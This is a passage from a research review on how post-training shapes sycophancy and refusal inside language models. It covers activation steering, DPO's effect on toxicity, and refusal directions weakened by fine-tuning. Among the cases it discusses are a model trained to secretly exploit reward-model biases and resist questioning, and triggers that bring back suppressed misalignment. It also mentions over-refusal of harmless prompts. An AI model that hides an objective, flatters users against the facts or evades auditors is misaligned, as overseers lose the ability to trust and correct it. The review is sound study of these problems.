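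To test for causation, the researchers swapped activations between prompts with and without an opinion. In Llama, inserting the activation from the prompt without an opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, whose output directly determines the answer. A swap there can transfer the answer regardless of which layer computed it. Swaps around layer 19 would have better tested the claim about location.

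Wang and colleagues also report that claims of expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model, and that the models do not encode the user's expertise. They base the second claim on an overlap between the activations for beginners and experts in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide real differences. The claim also conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that the speaker's reliability matters in models of similar size.

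An even narrower location appears in work that Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, presented at a workshop of the ICML conference in 2026. It covers eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and edits their weights instead of their activations. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part detects the pattern $v_i$ in its input and writes $u_i$ to its output with strength $\sigma_i$. In ten of the models, Noël found one MLP matrix in which reducing the strongest part lowered sycophancy on a forced-choice test. *Belief Without Justification*, a companion paper, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, in which no single part had this effect.

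These effects are large, and the edits worked in both directions. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the largest reductions by itself. On a two-option test, a model answering at random would still agree about half the time, but a drop of 77 points leaves agreement at 23% or less. Even so, the strongest part of a matrix probably contributes to many behaviours. Noël reports that heavy compression harms other abilities, although in one small Gemma model the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. If weakening a matrix reduces sycophancy, that matrix could detect the user's opinion, or it could carry a signal that other layers computed.

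Studies differ on which parts of a model produce sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues had little success intervening on MLPs, while Noël found that intervening on one MLP matrix was enough. These results need not conflict, because the studies examined different behaviours (capitulation in free text and deference on a forced choice) and used different interventions (adding a vector to an MLP's output and weakening part of its weights). *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) analysed over 200,000 alternative continuations from four models that reason at length before answering, and found that sycophancy built up gradually as they wrote. If so, no activation at the end of the prompt can fully determine whether such a model's answer will be sycophantic.

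### Objectives and internal variables

The next-token loss has no term for the reason behind a refusal, but researchers find a shared refusal direction inside models, additional components that differ by reason, and an estimate of harmfulness that appears earlier in the prompt. A benchmark's refusal rate combines the effects of all three, so two models could both refuse 30% of harmless prompts, one because it overestimates harm and the other despite estimating it correctly.

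"Sycophancy" also covers several variables. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. A penalty based on one direction could miss praise entirely or discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right. This may be one reason Fein and colleagues could not remove sycophancy from reward models by deleting a direction, although they did not test this explanation.

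Separate training goals can affect the same internal variable. Training Llama only to admit when it doesn't know something raised its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 26% to 60%, as we'd expect if knowledge and safety refusals share a direction. But the same training lowered the rate in Gemma, where the two directions were also similar, so a shared direction doesn't predict the outcome by itself. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying, which developers would normally treat as separate problems.

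The number of variables also seems to depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions. Gemma-3-12B's representations of the two were fairly unified, while Llama-3.1-8B's were more distinct. Most of this research describes finished models, and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) notes that researchers still understand little about how post-training changes a model's internals to produce sycophancy.

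## Interpretability: what post-training changes inside a model

Researchers can find a direction for refusal or agreement in a finished model, but that doesn't show whether post-training created it. To find out, they compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage. The later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights, so a direction usually means something similar in both. Directions in two separately trained models would not match up this way.

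The simplest comparison subtracts the activations that the two checkpoints compute for the same prompt:

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\mathrm{after}}(x) - h_{\mathrm{before}}(x)$$

Much of this difference may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Researchers use activation patching to find the relevant part. They run one checkpoint, replace some of its activations with those from the other, and measure how much of the change in behaviour this reproduces.

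Post-training can change a behaviour by using features the base model already has. Suppose a feature adds $a \cdot w$ to the logit of the user's answer, where $a$ is how active the feature is on a prompt and $w$ is how strongly the later layers respond to it. In a base model with $a = 0.1$ and $w = 2$, the feature adds only 0.2. Training could raise this to 2 by making the feature more active ($a = 1$) or by making the later layers more sensitive to it ($w = 20$). It could also build a new feature with the same effect. Steering sets $a$ by hand and so measures $w$, whereas a probe measures only $a$. A feature can therefore have a strong effect when steered even if a probe doesn't detect it in the same base model.

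### Toxic text after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) was an early study comparing a model before and after DPO. It attributed DPO's effect on toxic language to reduced activity in a few "toxic neurons" in the MLP layers. These neurons remained after training, so the model still had components that could produce toxic text.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on four models. They wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

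$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $m_i$, which depends on the input. The researchers picked the 256 neurons whose vectors were most similar to a toxicity direction. They then took the model from before DPO and set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. The table shows how toxic a classifier rated the models' continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

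| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the effect comes from small shifts spread over the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so much of the change cancels out. In two models, patching only the neurons that moved away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO did, probably because this leaves out the opposing shifts.

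Yang, Sondej and colleagues divide the helpful half into four groups of neurons, which they describe as having distinct roles. The groups are defined by two signs: whether $v_i$ points towards or away from toxicity, and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. The result is good evidence that the change is distributed, but it doesn't identify four mechanisms, because two signs always give four combinations.

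DPO hardly changed the vectors $v_i$, whose cosine similarity between their values before and after training was 0.99. The 2024 study therefore seems to have been right that the components remained, but its account of how DPO bypassed them was incomplete.

### Small changes to weights, large changes in behaviour

A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its old version and still have moved sideways by 14% of its length. Small changes also add up if they point the same way. If 10,000 neurons each shift an activation by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 10, compared with typically about 0.1 if the signs are random. Gradient descent produces shifts in the same direction because it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the same loss.

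Yang, Sondej and colleagues demonstrated this without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's MLP neurons by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same drop as with DPO. The edited model predicted ordinary text better than the DPO model did, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely.

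A small change to a weight matrix can also have a large effect on some inputs. For example, a random matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, scaled so that its output is about as long as its input, has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 64. The matrix $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one, has a norm of 1, or 1.6% of $W$'s. If we add it to $W$, it contributes about as much to the output as $W$ does for an input along $v$, and nothing for an input perpendicular to $v$.

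If activations along $v$ already reflected how harmful a request is, and later layers already turned $u$ into an apology, this small addition would make the model refuse harmful requests. The refusals would still depend on everything the model had learned in pretraining about how to estimate harm and write a refusal. The size of an update therefore reflects how much the model had left to learn, rather than how complicated the resulting computation is.

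For a similar reason, it means little that a training stage moves the final activations along one direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that for any two possible next tokens,

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \big\langle h(x),\; e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \big\rangle$$

where $h(x)$ is the final activation and $e_y$ is the output layer's vector for token $y$. This follows from the softmax and holds however the network computed $h(x)$. As long as the output vectors stay fixed, any change in the model's preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" has to appear as movement along the same line. *MetaSteer* also treats DPO's effect on the final activation as a shift along one direction. That is a stronger claim, and it rests on a local approximation.

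### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait. A model writes some responses that show the trait and some that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets.

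Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to be sycophantic, so the researchers described a character, Alex, as either a compulsive flatterer or intellectually honest. The model then continued a sentence about Alex, such as one in which Alex is asked whether a friend's business idea is brilliant. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't fit the character.

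The method first worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding the sycophancy vector from that point made the model's text more sycophantic. The direction may have existed earlier, but the method fails on checkpoints that can't yet write coherent text. Adding vectors from pretraining checkpoints to OLMo 3's post-trained versions made those more sycophantic too, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. The main results also held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, although its first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

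Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their experiments show that $w$ survives post-training, since the later layers still respond to a direction from the base model. They don't show that the post-trained model uses this direction when it flatters someone unprompted. Testing this would require removing the direction from the post-trained model and measuring whether ordinary sycophancy falls.

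The early and late directions are also less alike than the successful steering suggests. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, so only about 9% of the squared length is shared. The researchers also extracted three vectors for another trait, evil, one each from descriptions, dialogues and stories. Their pairwise cosines were below 0.5, but all three worked. As with refusal, many different directions can apparently produce a similar behaviour.

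The vector may also miss much of what SFT adds. Emotional validation was rare in the text used to compute it, but warm, validating advice accounts for much of the rise in social sycophancy after SFT.

Steering towards sycophancy became less effective after DPO, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe as suppression of the persona. But DPO nearly tripled OLMo 3's capitulation rate in Blank and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible because steering experiments measure the increase in sycophancy over the unsteered model. For example, if steering raises a score from 20 to 50 before DPO and from 35 to 50 after it, the effect has halved even though the unsteered model has become more sycophantic. The studies also used different prompts, and a model that is harder to steer towards flattery can still abandon its answers more readily than before.

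### Cues that base models mostly ignore

A second study of base models reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained models from five families. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted a flip when a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the answer the cue favoured. One of the seven kinds of cue was an answer suggested by the user, and others included an irrelevant fact, mislabelled examples, and a fake earlier reply from the assistant.

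Four of the five base models rarely flipped. The Llama 3.1 base model flipped on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for its post-trained version. A base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to flip, but that can't explain the whole difference, because OLMo 2 flipped on 5.3% of correctly answered questions as a base model and 57.7% after SFT.

Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its base model flipped more often than its post-trained version (5,580 against about 3,680). Its developers had used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned the behaviour from that data. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

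These low rates conflict with De Marez and colleagues' finding that base models flipped under pressure more often than tuned models. The two studies used different questions, formats and kinds of pressure, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the conflict. How base models handle a multiple-choice prompt may affect both results.

A base model could still register a cue without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues tried to use the base model's activations on the same prompts to predict which questions each post-trained model had flipped on. Because the prediction might reflect only how hard the questions were, they repeated the test with the cue removed. The table shows how often the prediction ranked a question the post-trained model had flipped on above one where it had resisted. Chance is 0.50, and Qwen is not included.

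| Cue | Post-trained activations | Base activations | Base activations, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning largely shapes how susceptible models are to such cues. The table supports this conclusion for most cues, but the cue closest to sycophancy already leaves a clear trace in base models, and averaging over all the cues hides it. That trace fits Yao and colleagues' view that deference starts in pretraining and that later training can strengthen it.

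The directions computed from base models had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.10 with those from the post-trained models. Post-training may have built something new, but noise could also explain the low cosines. If a base model's activations hardly differ between flipped and resisted questions, the direction computed from them is mostly noise, which lowers the cosine even if the underlying directions agree.

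In the post-trained models, subtracting these directions restored the correct answer on 7% to 20% of flipped questions, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers that had been correct. Subtracting random directions restored under 5%. Most flips remained, so either they have causes outside these directions or reversing them takes a stronger intervention.

### What the two studies measured

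The two sycophancy directions share a name but capture different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared text about a flatterer with text about an honest person, averaging activations over the words the model wrote, so their direction captures how a sycophantic character behaves. Gupta and colleagues compared questions on which a model followed a cue with questions on which it resisted, using activations at the last token before the answer. Their direction captures whether the model is about to follow a cue.

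Both conclusions could be true of one model. Pretraining might give it a feature for flattery that is active when a story contains a flatterer but not when a user suggests an answer to a quiz question. Steering would work in the base model because $w$ is already large, and a probe on quiz questions would find little because $a$ is close to zero there. SFT could then make this existing feature active whenever a user states a view, rather than create a new one.

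Alternatively, SFT may build a separate process for following cues and never use the flattery feature. Computing both directions in the same model could distinguish these possibilities. Neither study tested whether subtracting the flattery direction from a post-trained model stops it from following users' suggestions. If it did, that would be good evidence for redirection.

The studies also disagree, for a similar reason, about which stage matters most. In OLMo 2, the largest change in how often cues flip answers came during SFT, and the directions after SFT already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones. In OLMo 3, the largest change in the effect of steering towards sycophancy came during DPO. The OLMo 2 study measured how often models gave in, while the OLMo 3 study measured how they responded to an added vector, so we can't conclude that the two pipelines work differently.

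### Predicting and preventing a shift

If a direction survives from one stage to the next, developers could use it to screen training data. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed projecting the data onto a persona vector before fine-tuning, to predict how the trait will shift. For a dataset of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, a natural measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h(x,y),\, \hat v\rangle\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\langle h(x,y'),\, \hat v\rangle\big]$$

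where $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length one, $h$ is an average activation over the response, and $y'$ is what the model would have answered anyway. The second term matters because a model has little to learn from responses that resemble its own. If one dataset scores 3.0 and the model's own answers score 2.9, training should barely change the trait. A dataset that scores only 2.0 may change it much more if the model's own answers score 0.5.

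Yang and colleagues scored the training data of OLMo 3 and two other models for sycophancy using projections, without subtracting the projections of the model's own answers. They also computed the sycophancy direction at a single answer token, because their paired examples differed only there, but applied it to whole training examples. Both choices may help explain why cheerful maths problems about a farmer scored so high. A model's own solution to such a problem would probably mention the farmer too, so the subtraction would remove much of the score.

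Runjin Chen and colleagues also proposed adding the persona vector during fine-tuning to prevent the shift. The gradient of the loss shows why this could work. Suppose a training response begins with "You're right" and the model gives this opening a probability of 0.2. Treating the opening as one token, the prediction error is 0.8. If the added vector raises the opening's logit by 2, its probability becomes 0.65 and the error falls to 0.35, so the push on the weights is less than half as strong. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model has learned less of the trait than it would have without it.

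Both uses assume that the vector tracks the behaviour throughout training, and it may not. In Carneiro's runs, the activations alone would have suggested that sycophancy was rising, but the judge model measured less deference.

### Refusal after further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless, such as maths problems or medical questions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) observed this in *RefusalGuard*, but they studied the internal changes mainly in a harsher setting, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. They started from the cone of directions that control refusal in the original model and tracked three changes.

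The first is drift, in which harmful requests produce activations that lie less along the original refusal directions. The second is distortion, in which the activations that remain along those directions concentrate on fewer of them. The third is interference, in which the new training pushes activations along the refusal directions instead of around them. All three increased during training as refusals became less frequent.

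Drift measured against the original refusal directions is ambiguous, because a smaller projection could mean either that the refusal signal has weakened or that the model now carries it in a different direction. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri therefore also recomputed the refusal directions after fine-tuning, and found that they had moved too. The measure of interference is less convincing because it treats the gradient with respect to an activation as if training moved that activation directly, when training on one prompt changes the activations for another only through the parameters they share.

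Quantities that all change steadily over the same training run will be correlated whether or not one causes another. A better test is to prevent the drift and see whether refusals survive. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri froze the model's weights, trained small edits to its activations on the new data, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|P(\tilde h - h)\|^2\big]$$

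Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are an activation before and after the edit, and $P$ keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions. The model could still learn from the new data through changes in all other directions. As $\lambda$ increased, the model complied with fewer harmful requests and scored slightly lower on ordinary tasks.

This is good evidence that movement along these directions contributes to the loss of refusals, at least when training edits activations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights and may weaken refusal in other ways. The penalty also limits how far the model can move overall, which could by itself preserve refusals. Penalising movement along an equal number of random directions would separate the two effects.

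## Why a training signal does not settle the mechanism

Comparing checkpoints can reveal what a training stage changed inside a model. The training objective alone can't, because it scores only the model's outputs. For prompts $x$ and targets $y$ in a dataset $D$, the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big)\big]$$

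The weights affect the loss only through the output distribution $\pi_\theta$. Two networks with the same output distribution on every prompt in $D$ therefore have the same loss, even if they compute that distribution differently. The same is true of a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response. A loss that also penalises changes to activations, such as Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's, is an exception.

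### Differences in computation and in behaviour

Suppose three networks learn to output 0 for an input of 0 and 4 for an input of 2. One multiplies its input by 2, one adds its input to itself, and one squares it. All three have zero loss on these two inputs. The multiplying and adding networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. The squaring network outputs 9 for an input of 3, while the others output 6.

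The right new prompt can reveal a difference in behaviour between two networks, but finding a difference in computation may require measurements inside them. A network can also contain a branch that stays inactive on every training prompt, so that it works exactly like a network without the branch until a new prompt activates it.

Two models with identical outputs can respond differently to steering and further training, because both act on the internals. The two toy refusal classifiers in the kernel analysis had the same refusal logits, but only one could learn to accept requests to explain how to kill a Python process while still refusing requests to explain how to kill a person.

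### Three ways to agree with a user

Suppose every training conversation follows one pattern. The model answers a question, a well-informed user objects and names another answer, and the model earns a reward for accepting it. At least three internal policies would do equally well. The model could treat claims as evidence and weigh them by the speaker's reliability. It could predict what the person rating the reply will approve of. Or it could comply with any objection. They predict different behaviour in new situations:

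| Policy | The user only asks "Are you sure?" | The user passes on an objection from a discredited source that the user also distrusts | The prompt quotes a reliable reference book against the answer, but nobody present believes the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats claims as evidence | Keeps a confident answer | Keeps its answer | Moves towards the book's answer |
| Predicts the rater's approval | Retracts | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
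| Complies with any objection | Retracts | Retracts | Keeps its answer |

These predictions depend on some assumptions. For example, a policy that predicts approval would keep its answer after "Are you sure?" if it had learned that raters check facts. A network could also implement each policy in several ways. It could predict approval by estimating what the user believes, or by reacting to words that usually precede a good rating. The three tests would not distinguish between these implementations.

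Bayes' rule shows how little the training results contribute. The probability of a policy $M$ given the training behaviour $D$ is

$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M)\,P(M)$$

If all three policies predict the training responses equally well, seeing those responses doesn't change the policies' relative probabilities. Suppose these are 0.5 for evidence, 0.3 for approval and 0.2 for compliance before and after training. If the model then retracts an answer after "Are you sure?", which the policies predict with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively, their relative probabilities become 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36.

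Real models don't fit any single row. In Yao and colleagues' tests, base models behaved mostly as the first row predicts, but post-trained models often also gave in when a user only expressed doubt, so deference and capitulation seem to have partly different origins. Merely mentioning an option also moved the models towards it. None of the three policies explains this, which suggests a fourth policy of favouring whatever answer the prompt contains. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, but this doesn't show which policy a model follows, because any of them could operate in a network that also records which answer is true.

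### Two algorithms for one sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that small networks trained on modular addition can learn at least two different algorithms for it. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, 30° apart if there are 12 of them. The Clock algorithm adds the angles. For 8 and 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which for 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°. It answers 2 for that direction and for the opposite one, 30°, where the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 8 and 2, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The networks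 often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel, and one copy can make up for another's failures.

The algorithm a network learns changes abruptly with the network's width and the strength of its attention. So the task alone doesn't determine the algorithm, though the task and the architecture together narrow the possibilities.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network are more alike than they look. In both, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the clusters leave only one. On a 12-hour clock, one cluster might narrow the answer to 2, 6 and 10 and another to 2, 5, 8 and 11, which leaves only 2. Whether these networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. The same question arises for refusal, because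 two models might both estimate harm and then apologise, but use different neurons in different layers.

### Refusing without the usual directions

A larger experiment shows that a language model can learn to produce the same refusals in more than one way. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) started from chat models in which removing one direction stopped most refusals, then trained the models to refuse without that direction.

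In each round, they searched for a direction whose removal disabled refusal in the current model. They then removed this direction and all those found earlier from the activations on harmful prompts:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. They trained the model, with those directions disabled, to give its original refusals to 5,000 harmful prompts. A second loss term kept its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. They ran ten rounds.

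In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised the rate of harmful responses only from 0% to 1%. Three of the directions each made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when added alone. Coalson and Hong also trained another version on the same refusals but disabled only the newest direction in each round. Removing that version's ten directions raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 97%. The two versions learned from the same examples, but their refusals depend on very different internal structures.

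In this case, the difference in computation also changed the model's behaviour. Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2-2B both ways and tested both versions with prompts designed to get around refusals. The version with all earlier directions disabled gave a fifth as many harmful responses as the other. The two versions complied with harmless requests about equally often.

However, the ten directions aren't ten separate mechanisms. The last five were almost inactive in Llama even on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that their search can't detect. Ordinary training also didn't produce the two versions by chance, because disabling a direction changes what the network must do to lower its loss. The experiment shows that several mechanisms can produce the target refusals, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce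 each one.

### The same responses, different lessons

Changing the training prompt can also change what a model learns from the same responses. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used both Spanish and capitals, even when replying to unrelated prompts. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A model trained with a prompt about capitals instead learned Spanish but not capitals.

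The rules "always write Spanish" and "write Spanish when told to" produce the same responses on the training examples. GPT-4.1 already wrote Spanish when told to, so it had little to learn about writing Spanish when the prompt asked for it. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the weights less. The gradient of the next-token loss is small when the model already gives the response high probability, which is consistent with this explanation.

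A two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They first trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when its system prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". A later training prompt that relied on one of these associations suppressed the corresponding behaviour only if the model had gone through the first stage. The prompt and responses were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had already learned.

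Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. For insecure code, a prompt saying the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors had no such effect.

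The suppressed behaviour can return under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used the method on training data that otherwise led models to identify as Hitler. Models trained with one prompt never did so when the system prompt was empty, but did in 90% of responses when the researchers put the training prompt back. Slight paraphrases of that prompt had a similar effect. With another training prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misaligned answers. Testing these models only without a system prompt would have made them look much safer than they were.

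Researchers are still working out which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a related method to tie bad behaviour to an invented token, but prompts that negated the training instruction often still triggered it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by their wording and by the activations they produce in the fine-tuned model, and finds that similar activations predict whether the behaviour returns. Measuring the network's activations can therefore help predict behaviour that the training responses do not determine.

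Fine-tuning on the same sycophantic responses can also produce different amounts of sycophancy. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes adding a sycophancy direction to the activations during this fine-tuning, a variant of the preventative steering that Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed. Once the direction is removed after training, the model can be less sycophantic than it would be after ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting the direction during training could have the opposite effect, because the weights must then compensate for the subtraction.

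### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective so that others could practise finding it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B that outside researchers can examine.

The training involved 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. According to *When are concealment features learned*, the model first learned about these biases from synthetic documents. Preference optimisation then taught it to exploit them, and adversarial training taught it to resist questions about what it was doing.

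A model might add unnecessary chocolate to a recipe for at least two reasons. It might have learned a collection of separate habits, or it might be trying to produce whatever it believes reward models score highly. The two explanations predict different behaviour on a bias that the model has read about but never practised exploiting. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* concludes from tests of generalisation that the model has internalised its objective. If a model exploits a bias it has never practised exploiting, that is evidence against a collection of habits learned by practice. It is weaker evidence for a general aim, because the model could also be applying what it had read about each bias separately.

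Later audits show how much information the model contains about its training. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights that becomes active only after the model has responded, and trained those weights to review the response honestly. Their best version flagged 96.6% of responses that showed one of the biases and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. Without the added weights, the model never reported a bias. An ordinary Llama 3.3 flagged 46.1% of the same responses, so many biased responses can be detected from the text alone.

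Some reviews also named the invented bias, such as the reward model favouring mentions of a country's population. The reviewer's training data contained none of these biases, so this information must have come from the audited model. But Dietz and colleagues had trained the reviewer to explain misbehaviour, and a model can contain information about a bias without that information having caused a particular response.

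*Diff Mining* (2026) recovers similar information by comparing the model's token probabilities with those from before fine-tuning. It found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, and "AI" was among the top tokens. This identifies what the training was about, but to find out whether the model pursues approval as a goal, researchers would need to change its belief about what reward models prefer and see whether its responses change to match.

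### What the training process can explain

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems whose goal is reward. On his account, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and bin it, which doesn't require the robot to represent reward. Likewise, rewarding a model for agreeing with users isn't enough reason to expect that it works by predicting their approval.

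Turner limits this claim to policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Language models raise a more specific problem because they are pretrained on text about rewards and raters, so a reinforcement learning update can strengthen a computation about approval that already exists. Turner has since accepted this point. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to act on claims about reward models, though doing so took deliberate effort.

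McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model's strengths and failures should reflect the task it was trained on, predicting text, so it should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. Researchers can use this argument to predict errors without knowing the model's internals, but for the same reason it doesn't show which mechanism the model uses. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, learned different mechanisms from the same task. Preference optimisation gives assistants a further task, and text prediction alone may be a poor guide to how they perform it.

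Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, argues that the history of training matters as well as its objective. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares trained networks to organisms, which can carry features that have lost their function. Such leftovers look essential to someone who studies only the finished network. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes image networks with neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from forming during training improves the network's performance, even though they look like the key to its success.

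Interventions on a finished network don't fully solve this problem. Switching off a neuron may damage a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with other parts, even if it has no particular role in French. Seeing a structure and an ability appear at the same time in training gives additional evidence that they are linked. Saphra describes a language model in which a kind of internal structure formed shortly before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar.

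But two things can appear together without one causing the other, and Saphra herself says that causal claims need interventions. The stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy, for example, showed when capitulation rose in OLMo 3, but finding out much about why required retraining with different teacher models. Developers also rarely release intermediate checkpoints of their largest models.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from this ambiguity. In their behavioural selection model, they consider which "cognitive patterns" would cause actions that lead training to preserve those same patterns. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that would do this. One seeks reward or continued influence for its own sake, another seeks influence as a means to some long-term goal, and the third is a collection of habits that training happened to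 favour, such as flattering the user.

All three can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. The model rules out patterns that training would have eliminated, but ranking the rest requires further assumptions. The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could turn out to be the main influence.

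### How far training narrows the candidates

The obvious reply to all this is that training doesn't pick at random among the networks that fit the data. Even when two networks have the same loss, they can receive different updates, because the gradient depends on the internals. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = wx$ and another computes $f(x) = uvx$, with $w = uv = 1$. Their outputs are identical for every input. With an error of $e = f(x) - y$ and a squared-error loss of $e^2/2$, one small step changes their slopes by

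$$\Delta w = -\eta\, e\, x, \qquad \Delta(uv) \approx -\eta\, e\, x\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both 1, the second slope changes twice as fast as the first. If $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 0.5, it changes 4.25 times as fast. In a larger network, such differences affect which of many possible solutions a training run reaches.

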